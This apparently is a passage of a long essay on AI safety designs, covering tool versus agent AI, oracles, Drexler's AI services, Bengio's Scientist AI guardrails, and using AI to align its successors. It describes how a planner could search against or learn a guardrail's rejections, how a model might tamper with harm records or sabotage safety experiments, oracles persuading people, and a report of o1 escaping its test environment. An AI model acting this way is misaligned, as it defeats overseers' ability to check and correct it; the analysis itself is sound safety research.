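Karnofsky was right that a tool has no need to *want* anything from its user. A wide search can still find harmful plans, because the best-scoring plan may score well for a reason the user wouldn't accept. *Tools want to become agents* gives one example. Suppose someone asks an adviser for the best plan that uses only the resources they control. The adviser is one of those resources, and possibly the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act. The factory owners might ask how to get the most output from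 their reactor, and the adviser might answer that they should connect it to the valves. This advice could be honest, and correct about output.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared four forms that a very capable AI might take:

| Type | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Choose the questions and act on the answers |
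| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Give each command |
| Sovereign | Pursues broad goals without waiting for commands | Choose the goals in advance |
| Tool | Works like ordinary software, with no goals of its own | Operate it and use the results |

Karnofsky had insisted that his tool was not an oracle. He thought most writers used "oracle" to mean an agent with its own goals that people had locked in a box and could only question. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had examined such systems in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found that even an AI limited to answering questions was hard to control. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* lists some of what they covered, including physical confinement, the risk that the oracle talks people into helping it, and utility indifference, which means designing an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by influencing a particular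 event.

Bostrom thought oracles had advantages. They are the easiest type of AI to confine, and people can use an oracle they don't trust if its answers are hard to find but easy to verify. This works for formal proofs but not for a factory design. A genie, which carries out commands, can also show the user the likely results of a command before acting, which brings it close to Karnofsky's tool.

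Bostrom worried about tools for a different reason. Software that searches widely may find solutions its designers never considered, such as taking computing power from somebody else. If the software also plans its own search, it might carry out such a step while still working on the answer. He suggested that giving a system an explicit goal could sometimes make it more predictable, because people would at least know where to look to find out what it was pursuing. In *Superintelligence 16*, an online reading group's discussion of this part of Bostrom's book, one participant doubted that a strong search amounts to a goal. They were fairly sure that no agent would emerge while they ran a modern constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions. That seems right for a solver whose conditions concern only a timetable, but much less certain for one with a model of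 the people reading its output.

Bostrom also argued that an AI able to answer any question in ordinary language would need to be about as capable as any other general AI. People who could build one could probably also build an AI that understands their intentions fairly well. If so, the oracle saves little work, as in the method form of the redundancy argument. However, an AI can understand people's intentions without acting on them.

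### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued for keeping functions separate. He expected general ability to come from many AI services, each with a limited task, including some that develop new services. He called this model comprehensive AI services. Some services would be agents, but no single system would need to pursue long-term goals across the whole world. A general agent would have to contain the same functions, but the divisions between them would be hidden.

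Drexler described a chain of components for engineering design. One discusses the client's wishes in ordinary language, and another turns them into a technical specification. The core then proposes, simulates and scores designs, while a library stores useful results. None of these components has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Drexler didn't think human involvement would slow the process much, because finding out what people want is part of designing something for them.

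He also proposed a way to stop an adviser from manipulating its client. Let *q* be the chance that the client accepts a piece of advice, and *V* its expected value to the client if they do. An adviser that developers optimise for results will try to maximise

*q* × *V*,

and so gains by making its advice more persuasive. Drexler would have developers optimise for *V* alone, the value *given* that the client accepts. Suppose the best factory design is worth 10, and the owners would accept it 40% of the time after an honest description and 90% of the time after a misleading one. By the first measure the honest description scores 4 and the misleading one 9. By the second, both score 10, so misleading the owners gains nothing.

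Nothing here rewards honesty either, so the adviser would need separate training to describe its options accurately. The design might also be harmful in a way that *V* leaves out, and Drexler says avoiding this depends on how well the system assesses its options. *V* is also hard to measure, because developers may wait years to learn whether a piece of advice worked. They find out quickly whether people like it, and RLHF rewards what people like. Drexler expected competition between developers to favour appealing advice over good advice, as it already does with news.

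### When other people build agents

Even a perfectly safe adviser does not protect people from agents that others run. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that competition would push people towards agents.

The first is economic. People don't want excellent directions so much as to arrive without driving. They also slow things down. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

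1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If human approval takes up a fraction *h* of the time a process originally needed, the process can never run more than 1/*h* times as fast, however fast the AI becomes. If approval takes half the time, for example, the limit is twice as fast. People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, from around 2007 teams increasingly won because the person on the other team made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square.

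Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose the factory's designer wants to know the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, above which a mixture becomes unstable. Finding it to within a tenth of a degree would take roughly 1,000 tests at random temperatures. An AI that chooses each test to halve the remaining range would need only 10.

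This example doesn't rule out tools, since the owners could approve 10 tests in an afternoon. Much of Gwern's other evidence concerns choices inside a neural network, such as which part of an image to examine. A program can make those choices without any power over the outside world. Acting gives a larger advantage in skills that take millions of attempts to learn, such as controlling a robot arm, because nobody could approve each movement.

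In response to the economic argument, Drexler accepted that AI would take over fast decisions, such as aiming defensive missiles, but saw little reason for people to hand over slow ones. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader short of time can pick one quickly. Governments have spent decades revising nuclear strategies that allow for a response within minutes. The factory fits this pattern fairly well, since the owners can take months over the design, while the control system has to adjust the reactor every second.

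But Drexler didn't think that good advice would remove the danger from agents. Services able to build anything could also build a dangerous agent, and he expected somebody to do so unless others prevented it. He hoped that by then people would have very capable security systems, with far more resources than any one agent. Karnofsky had also concluded that it would take security measures to stop people in a race for power, since anyone reckless enough to launch an untested agent would probably ignore theories about safe goals. Bostrom pointed out that an operator with a monopoly on a powerful oracle could be dangerous too, even if every answer were true.

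### Looking back from 2026

Karnofsky gave up much of his argument within four years. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about advanced AI. The longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, from Open Philanthropy, says that he then saw no AI researchers making that argument. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which seemed to make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. He still thought tool AI had some potential.

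For several years afterwards, AI developed more as he had first expected. Language models learned a great deal by predicting text, without acting in the world. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* reviews Drexler's earlier forecasts, and he counted this as support for his view that learning doesn't require a system to strive for anything. It also counts against the stronger versions of Gwern's claim about intelligence. Yudkowsky had treated understanding a user's wishes as an unsolved step, and language models turned out to do it quite well. Drexler noted that they also provide the models of human approval he had hoped for.

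He was less satisfied with other parts of his forecast. He had imagined many specialised systems, but one general model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, which weakened his argument that a single general agent would be unnecessarily complicated. He still saw no persuasive case for building such an agent, but thought somebody probably would. He also noted that a model with no goals of its own can play the part of a system that has them, and will propose plans for world conquest if prompted to.

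Agents are now in wide use, as Gwern predicted. Claude wrote its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem largely alone, and requiring a person to approve every line would have made the project impossible. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI risk, says the change came partly because users want agents and selling them makes business sense. It adds that training on harder problems tends to make systems behave more like agents, whether or not developers intend it. OpenAI's o1 once got out of its test environment to fix a fault that was keeping it from completing its task.

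Karnofsky's claim that a tool and an agent differ in only one step has held up well, but it now weakens his argument. A language model writes out a command, and a short program either displays it to a person or runs it. The factory owners can therefore still use the best available model purely as an adviser, but a competitor with the same model can connect it to the valves by changing a few lines of code.

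## Honest predictors as guardrails, and as agents

Anyone who connects a powerful model to the factory's valves will want something to check its commands before they take effect. Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, proposes building the checker from Scientist AI, a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* suggests that people could ask it, for example, whether a drug will treat a lung disease or whether running a piece of code would create a security risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, argues that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting and proposes using the predictor to double-check the actions that agents propose. By April 2026, Bengio also wanted to turn the predictor itself into an agent, which would make the agent it was guarding redundant.

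### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Bengio thinks today's language models pick up goals nobody chose, because they first learn to imitate people, who want to survive, and then learn to please the people who rate them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would instead train a model to find the best explanation of what people have written.

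The first step would be to label the data. Most text would be labelled only as a record that somebody said something. If a supplier claims in a brochure that a mixture of chemicals is stable, the model learns that the supplier made the claim, but not that the claim is true. Only measurements, program outputs and proved theorems would be labelled as facts.

A component called the explainer then suggests statements that might account for each record. These must always include the claim itself, so the predictor must assign a probability to "the mixture is stable" as well as to "the supplier wants to sell it". After training, people can ask the predictor about the mixture itself, not just about what somebody would say about it.

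The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would give to every theory after seeing the data. For each theory,

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).

The first factor on the right is the prior, the theory's probability before any data, which Bengio and his co-authors would make higher for simpler theories. The second measures how strongly the theory predicted the data. The answer to a question is the average of all the theories' answers, weighted by their probabilities. No computer could calculate this average exactly for theories of the whole world, so training only brings the predictor closer to it.

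Bengio and colleagues call the predictor disinterested because training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its future forecasts would have a reason to make the world easier to predict, and Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it could do so by killing everyone. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of past data. It could still predict the effects of its own answers, which matters when, for example, an election forecast might influence voters, but training would not favour one result over another.

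The predictor's honesty is less certain. People can confirm most of the facts it trains on, so it could turn out to be a human simulator, which gives the answers people would believe. Bengio and his co-authors expect training to favor the truth because one real fact can explain what many different people say, but they treat this as an assumption that still has to be tested in experiments. They also accept that the predictor might have beliefs it can't put into words. A summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes the hoped-for system as one that may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

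*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that nobody can learn what causes what from observation alone unless they make assumptions, because two things that happen together may share a cause. A commenter replied that good assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that such a system would only index what humans already know. But records of experiments are data too. If engineers once heated the mixture on purpose and it became unstable, the predictor can learn from what they did. Bengio adds that the predictor could work out which new experiment would be most informative.

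### Blocking actions that might do harm

Used as a guardrail, the predictor estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm. Suppose an AI agent proposes to run the reactor hot, and three theories about the mixture fit the data so far:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of an explosion if the reactor runs hot |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture is stable | 90% | 0.1% |
| The mixture is slightly unstable | 9% | 5% |
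| The mixture becomes very unstable on hot days | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average is about 1.1%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2% would allow the action. If the third theory is true, the owners have accepted a 60% chance of an explosion.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories, one of which is right, though it isn't known which. The safest policy is to rely on the theory under which harm is most likely, but that theory may be very implausible. They propose two ways to restrict this policy to theories that are still credible.

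The simpler rule picks the theory with the largest product of probability and harm, and uses that theory's estimate. Here it picks the third theory, since 1% × 60% is larger than the other two products, and so it blocks the action. Bengio and his co-authors prove that, with enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The proof doesn't show how much data is enough, and it requires independent observations from a source that never changes. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions doesn't meet that condition.

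The other rule doesn't need independent data. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it kept. In the example, an α of 20% keeps only the first theory and gives an estimate of 0.1%. An α of 5% keeps two theories and raises the estimate to 5%, and an α of 0.5% keeps all three and raises it to 60%.

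This rule comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action at every moment, provided that

α < δ × P(true theory),

where P(true theory) is the prior probability of the true theory. The proof works because data can mislead, but not too often. The chance that the true theory ever falls below δ times its starting probability is at most δ, so with a small enough α the rule almost always keeps it.

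The true theory must be on the list from the start, and nobody knows its prior. If that prior is one in a thousand and the owners want to be 95% sure, α has to be below 0.00005. The guardrail may then have to account for a theory with a probability of one in 20,000, and there is probably a theory that unlikely in which opening a window causes an explosion.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the result, argues that the guarantee is circular because it requires the true theory to be on the list. To check that requirement, people would have to establish that the system's picture of the world is good enough wherever harm is possible, which is most of what they wanted the guarantee to give them. If the data are independent and the true theory is not on the list, the probabilities settle on the theories that are closest to the truth overall, which may still be wrong about explosions.

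In 2026, Bengio and colleagues answered a similar worry by making the list of theories enormous. They allow any theory that can be written as a computer program, so the list very likely includes a correct one. However, this makes the earlier guarantee much less useful. If each extra binary digit in a program halves its prior, a true theory that takes 1,000 digits to write starts with a probability of around 2<sup>−1000</sup>. α has to be smaller still, so the guardrail blocks almost everything.

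As long as records of harm are accurate, no data can distinguish a theory that predicts when harm happens from one that predicts when somebody *records* harm. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm. If an attempt succeeded, the false records would count as evidence against the true theory.

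Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a game with ten levers. Each lever gives a random reward around an average that the agent has to learn. The machine explodes if any single reward is too large, so the best levers are also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls for each guardrail. With α close to zero, the guardrail built on the second rule rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With α in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule in practice, at least in a setting this simple.

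Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, has a 93% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>) of causing at least one. The factory's control system might act every second, so the owners would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each action.

### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

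These guarantees assume that the guardrail calculates its probabilities correctly, but a neural network will make mistakes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* deals with the possibility that training produces a predictor whose mistakes happen to hide danger. Bengio and his co-authors choose a particular harm and a limit on how much the system may add to its odds. They call a predictor dangerous if it would exceed that limit, compared with never answering, even when a guardrail based on its own estimates checks every answer. They prove that

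Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose we sort a huge number of untrained networks with random settings into groups by how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

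The proof takes only a few lines, and nearly everything depends on whether the two numbers are small. Nobody can calculate either of them directly. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because nothing in training points towards the dangerous predictors. For *R*, they give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be

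0.01<sup>10,000</sup> = 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

They offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But it shows how much the argument gains from treating the mistakes as independent. Mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. If 1% of predictors had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless, and the chatbot did its damage through flattery, that 1% might make all 10,000 mistakes.

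The argument covers harms that need many coordinated mistakes or some very large ones, but the owners may need only one answer, about whether to build the factory. If the right estimate is a 5% chance of an explosion and the predictor gives 1%, that one fairly modest error could be enough to cause harm.

The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, because it compares the predictor with the Bayesian posterior, not with the world. If nothing in the data hints at the hot-day reaction, even a perfect reasoner would give the explosion a low probability, and a predictor that did the same would count as safe under the theorem. Bengio and his co-authors also exclude deliberate misuse, questions designed to fool the predictor, and agents that people build on top of it. They claim to have reduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, not to have solved it.

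The guarantee requires developers to train the predictor from scratch, which Bengio thinks would cost billions of dollars at the scale of the leading models. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy by April 2026. It plans to begin by training small models from scratch and adapting existing large ones, though the guarantee would not apply to the adapted models.

### From predictor to policy

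Until recently, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours on 16 April 2026, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that the world wants agents. Bengio's answer in the interview was that an honest predictor is already most of an agent. For each action *a*, people can ask it for

P(the user's goal is achieved and nobody is harmed | *a*)

and take the action with the highest probability. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy, so the predictor yields a policy without any reinforcement learning. Wiblin remarked that this had once been a *criticism* of the plan, because it seemed too easy to turn the predictor into an agent. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes that criticism, pointing out that no theorem about training can stop people from adding a program that acts on the predictor's answers. Bengio now wants to add such a program himself and keep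 the guarantees.

This is the component form of the redundancy argument, and in this case the scheme's own author has adopted it. In the original plan, an untrusted agent did the work and a trusted predictor checked it. But a predictor that can foresee the results of whatever a capable agent might do can also compare those results and choose between them, so *c* has reached *g* and the untrusted agent adds only risk.

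Bengio also has a practical reason for using one system as both guardrail and agent. A guardrail much less capable than the agent may miss its attempts to deceive, while an equally capable one roughly doubles the computing cost. A company that has paid for a trustworthy system as capable as its agent has little reason to keep the separate agent.

A predictor that only knows about harm could not replace the agent in this way. Bengio expects such a specialised guardrail to need less computing power than the agent it checks, so the original scheme makes sense in some cases. To replace the agent, a predictor would also have to suggest promising actions, because there are too many possible actions to score them all, just as a proof kernel can't find long proofs by trying every string of symbols. Bengio has one network answer questions about both which action to take and how much harm it would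 do.

The guarantees don't yet cover the agent. Bengio said in April that the same kind of mathematics could cover it, but the paper he and his colleagues published that summer leaves agents for future work.

### Searching against the checker

Like the SmartVault's reporter, an honest predictor can become less reliable when somebody searches for actions that it rates highly. Suppose it wrongly passes one harmful plan in a million, and 1% of all the possible plans for the factory are harmful:

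| Plans searched | Harmful plans among them | Harmful plans expected to pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |

In the last row, about ten harmful plans end up alongside 990 million harmless ones. The winner would almost certainly be harmless if danger were unrelated to score, but dangerous plans often score well. For example, a plant with no backup valves is cheaper, and a reactor that runs too hot makes more product. If the ten harmful plans have the highest scores, the search will choose one of them.

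*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives an example similar to the adviser that recommends connecting itself to the valves, in which the best answer to "How do we cure cancer?" might include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail could block this answer by predicting what would happen if the user received it, but whether it would depends on the same estimates that the search is optimizing against.

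Going back to two separate systems doesn't remove this pressure. An untrusted planner can search a billion plans and submit only the one it predicts will pass the guardrail and score best. The guardrail then evaluates a single plan, but that plan was still selected partly for its predicted ability to pass. To search this way, the planner needs some information about what the guardrail will accept, and Bengio warns that it could get this from a record of past rejections.

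Separating the planner from the guardrail helps when it limits the planner's search for a harmful proposal that the guardrail will pass. Suppose the guardrail passes about one harmful proposal in a million, and the owners allow the planner 1,000 proposals. If the planner can't predict the verdicts, the chance that any harmful proposal passes is only about one in a thousand, even if the planner aims to cause harm and every proposal is harmful. A planner that can predict the verdicts may need only one proposal. The owners should therefore keep the guardrail's reasons secret and stop after a few rejections, though they will sometimes lose a good design that needed one more revision.

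*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a more restricted AI, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from answers that people already know or strongly suspect to be safe. The factory's owners could have human engineers prepare 20 designs and let the AI pick one. However clever the AI is, it can't do worse than the worst of the 20. But it also can't propose a better design of its own, which is why the owners wanted a more capable system.

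Bengio accepts that a guardrail facing a fully adversarial agent is "hopeless", because there will always be some way past it. He proposes training the policy and the guardrail together, so that neither is trained to defeat the other. The predictor would also estimate how far to trust each of its answers, and the policy would avoid actions whose risk it couldn't judge. For example, the system could reject a plan with an estimated 0.1% chance of harm if the true figure could plausibly be as high as 5%.

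This should help, because many mistakes happen where a model has seen little data and its estimated uncertainty is high. If the extra check caught 99% of the harmful plans that would otherwise pass, a search through a billion plans would let through an expected 0.1 harmful plans instead of ten. But a search a hundred times larger would again let through ten, all of them plans that the predictor judged wrongly with high confidence. So joint training allows a wider search but doesn't make an unlimited one safe.

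The same difficulty affects the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". This doesn't worry them, because their scheme uses the definition only in the guardrail, where it doesn't have to be perfect. That is reasonable for a predictor that answers questions, but less reassuring for an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plans, because the search could find a gap in the definition. If a good enough definition would already solve alignment, the circular form of the redundancy argument applies to any agent that needs one.

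### Tests with language models

Nobody has built a full Scientist AI, but researchers already use ordinary language models to predict the consequences of an agent's actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four models as agents in two environments, digital office work and simulated household tasks. In the main tests, each model predicted the consequences of its own actions. The agent worked without predictions, with predictions it could choose to consult, or with a guardrail that used predictions to block actions and prompt the agent for new ones.

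On the office tasks, the researchers scored safety by how well the agent kept to limits on tools, files and information:

| Agent | Safety score: no predictions / optional / blocking | Task completion: no predictions / optional / blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
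| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

Blocking made all four agents safer on the office tasks, a better result than the paper's title suggests. Optional predictions made two of them slightly less safe, so safety didn't rise steadily as predictions played a larger part. On the household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed safely from 20.4% to 33.0%, but lowered it from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM and barely changed it for the other two. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens on the office tasks and three times as many on the household tasks.

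Zhao and colleagues then had seven models predict risks in recorded runs. Several missed many more risks when they had to look beyond the next action, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly high. When most actions are safe, a model can be right most of the time without ever giving a warning. The factory's owners care mostly about the rare exceptions, and the hot-day reaction might come months after the decision that made it possible.

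The researchers tested whether the content of the predictions mattered by altering it. Replacing the feedback to the Qwen agent with irrelevant text raised its safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered its task completion by 10.5 points. When they reversed the predictions, safety reached 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so some of the benefit of blocking may come from interrupting the agent rather than from predicting what it would do.

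In another version, the guardrail ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and reported the immediate result instead of predicting it. The safety score was 84.7, close to the 85.1 with ordinary predictions. Agents still broke rules later in a task after the guardrail had correctly checked an individual action. These models were not Scientist AI, and an honest predictor might predict further ahead than they did. But better predictions of the next step would probably not have made this agent much safer, because a series of actions can do harm that no single check reveals.

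## Using an AI to align its successor

Many of the schemes so far depend on something that nobody yet knows how to do. For example, amplification needs an overseer who can tell what a model is thinking, and debate needs a way to tell whether the debaters are holding arguments back. People could keep working on these problems themselves or ask an AI to solve them.

Leike described this plan in 2022, when he led alignment research at OpenAI. He wanted a minimal viable product for alignment, "building a sufficiently aligned AI system that accelerates alignment research", so that people could use it to align more capable systems. Because the system must already be "sufficiently aligned", the plan is open to the circular form of the redundancy argument. Suppose the company that made the factory's designer is planning a more capable model, and asks the present one how to keep the new one honest.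 The company shouldn't rely on the answer unless it has good reason to trust the present model, and if it does, it seems to have solved the problem already.

But it would have solved the problem only for the current model. Its method might work only while people can follow most of what a model does, and so might fail on the next model. The plan makes sense if such a method can produce a trustworthy assistant that can then help find a method that works on its successor.

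### An assistant as good as human experts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the plan most fully in two essays from 2025. In *AI for AI safety*, he called automated alignment research the most important way to use AI to make AI safer. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he examined how it might fail. His goal is an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, though people might still supervise it.

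A safe superintelligence would itself qualify as such an assistant, so building the assistant can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the assistant and let it help with the rest. But they might be able to build only the assistant unaided, and would then need its help. Carlsmith worries mainly that AI will greatly speed up the work of making AI more capable, and that human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to keep up.

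This shows that the assistant is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, but the plan depends on it being much easier. If nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence lies in making the assistant trustworthy, the method form of the redundancy argument succeeds, because the same method would work on both. Carlsmith accepts that someone could believe this, but he expects a superintelligence to create many problems that the assistant doesn't.

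How hard the assistant is to build also depends on what people must trust it to do. In an online exchange about the plan, a critic argued that giving even a weak AI human values would take a very deep understanding of how minds work, and that most of this understanding would carry over to superintelligence. The plan's defender had meant only that the assistant must not plot against its developers, must accept correction, and must really try to do good work. A company can trust its accountant in much the same way without sharing the accountant's view of what makes a good life. This is still a lot to ask, because the assistant would have to keep trying on open-ended tasks where people can't easily tell whether it is trying.

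Developers would need to trust the assistant even less if they checked its work. Carlsmith considers a last resort in which developers use AI systems that may be scheming, that is, secretly working against them. He says this "should scare us". He would use such systems only temporarily, on research that people can check very thoroughly, until that research showed how to rule out scheming. The assistant would then be an untrusted component, and the plan would no longer depend on starting with an aligned AI.

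### Small steps between generations

In a 2017 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he was optimistic about a gradual approach because people can build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before anyone tries to build one with an IQ of 200. Developers would never have to align a very powerful system all at once, because they would always have the help of one nearly as capable. The argument has the same structure as the induction in amplification.

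Buck Shlegeris, who worked on amplification with Christiano, guessed Yudkowsky would reply that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 "would indeed be super handy", but that people are unlikely to have one. On this view, the learning process needed to produce even a fairly stupid aligned AI might already be powerful enough to produce hidden systems with goals of their own. Building a long series of aligned systems would also be slow, so somebody less careful would probably build the IQ-200 system directly.

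Christiano answered that the series starts with systems below human level, much like those that already existed, and that anyone who thought it couldn't start should be able to say what such systems would fail to do. Since then, AI systems have become useful in alignment research, which supports his view of the early steps. The later steps are still in dispute, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI able to make real progress on aligning a superintelligence would already be dangerous.

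We can state the disagreement using *g*, *v* and *c*, where the task is now to find out how to make the next model trustworthy. Suppose developers can trust systems with an ability of up to 7 (*c* = 7) and want to build one with an ability of 8. If the research takes an ability of 7 (*g* = 7), a trusted system can do it. This raises *c* to 8, and the developers can try to repeat the process. If the research takes an ability of 9 (*g* = 9), they would need an untrusted system with that ability, and could use its results only if checking them took an ability of 7 or less. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect believe that *g* is above *c* for the research that matters, so in their view the approach can work only if *v* is no higher than *c*.

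The capability gap between successive models may not stay small. A researcher at Anthropic called this approach the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance of working, but worried that AI capabilities are growing exponentially, which would widen the gap with each new model. Critics replied that this depends on how capability is measured. In computer chess, hardware became 100 to 1,000 times faster each decade, while the programs' Elo ratings rose fairly steadily, by about 400 points a decade. Neither measure shows how much harder each new model is to oversee, which is what matters here.

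The same researcher was most worried about sabotage. A misaligned model doesn't need to be able to seize power itself if it can help design a successor that shares its goals, since the successor could seize power later. The model might spoil a safety experiment by reversing a plus or minus sign, which takes so little thought that the sabotage might not show up in its written reasoning. Another participant answered that the model would have to think much harder if developers cross-checked its work and set traps for it.

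Bengio argues that untrusted systems should not design their successors. He proposes that people do safety research with the help of his honest predictor, which would remove one motive for sabotage if anyone managed to build it. Sabotage also does more damage in designing a successor than in designing a factory, because a hidden flaw in a factory ruins one plant, while a flaw in the method for training models could affect every later model.

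### Clients who don't understand the problem

The plan could also fail with an honest assistant. Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert tries to explain why this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects people who ask an AI to solve alignment to be in the client's position.

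In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model produces whatever text would probably follow such a question on the internet. A researcher examines it with interpretability tools and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone, so the researcher's boss trusts the answer, even though it has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. This mistake fits early language models better than later ones, which developers train to answer questions, and Wentworth expects the real mistakes to be subtler. Trial and error wouldn't correct them, because people who don't notice a failure have no reason to try again.

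Wentworth's remedy is for the clients to become experts, or at least to learn more about aligning systems smarter than people. This comes close to the redundancy argument, with people as the trusted part, since clients who understood the problem well enough to commission a solution might be able to find one themselves. But he also thinks partial knowledge usually helps a client get better results, so people don't have to reach *g* before the assistant becomes useful.

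A reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that checking alignment work is easier than doing it, since otherwise someone who had solved alignment could not convince anyone else. The reviewer thought careful developers might get some value from the plan by taking one step at a time and thinking hard about each proposal. A reckless company might ask its own AI about safety and carry out the reckless plan it suggested.

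Wentworth accepts that weak AI systems can help. In a conversation written up by Eli, another participant in these debates, Wentworth asked whether systems too weak to be dangerous could help *enough*. The work left to people limits the speedup, so AI that does half the work can at most double the speed, and AI that does 90% of it can at most multiply the speed by ten. Wentworth thought that people would either solve alignment anyway or miss by more than a factor of ten, so doubling the speed probably wouldn't change the outcome. Eli basically agreed. He put the chance that safe systems could do 90% or more of the work below 50%, but didn't think the idea crazy.

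### How hard alignment research is to check

People can judge a physics textbook by working through its equations or by finding out who wrote it. Carlsmith points out that scientists use both kinds of evidence to judge each other's work. They usually have some reason to think a colleague is trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to think this of an AI, so they have to check its results more carefully.

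How well they can do this depends on the research. Carlsmith's distinctions come to roughly this:

| Kind of work | Example | How people tell whether it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a measured score | Making a model flatter its users less often | Run the test again |
| Experimental science | Finding out why the model flatters them | Use the explanation to predict new results |
| Conceptual research | Deciding whether all the evidence shows that a model is safe | Think about it and argue |

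He is fairly optimistic about experimental work, because people have a good record of judging it in other sciences. Their record is much worse in areas like philosophy, where they can only think and argue. He therefore proposes automating experimental research first, and using it to improve interpretability and scalable oversight until people can trust AI with conceptual research too.

This works only if developers can build the first trustworthy assistant without much new conceptual research. If they needed a lot of AI help with that research, Carlsmith writes, then "on pain of circularity" the help would have to come from something other than the assistant. He is cautiously optimistic that developers will mostly need the kinds of experiments researchers already do. The circular form of the argument would succeed if he is wrong and no weaker or untrusted system could provide the help.

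A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that the problem may be permanent. People can measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue or global chip production, but they must ultimately rely on their own fallible judgement to decide whether an AI is aligned. A company that fails to build a more capable model can also try again, while a serious enough alignment failure might leave no one able to.

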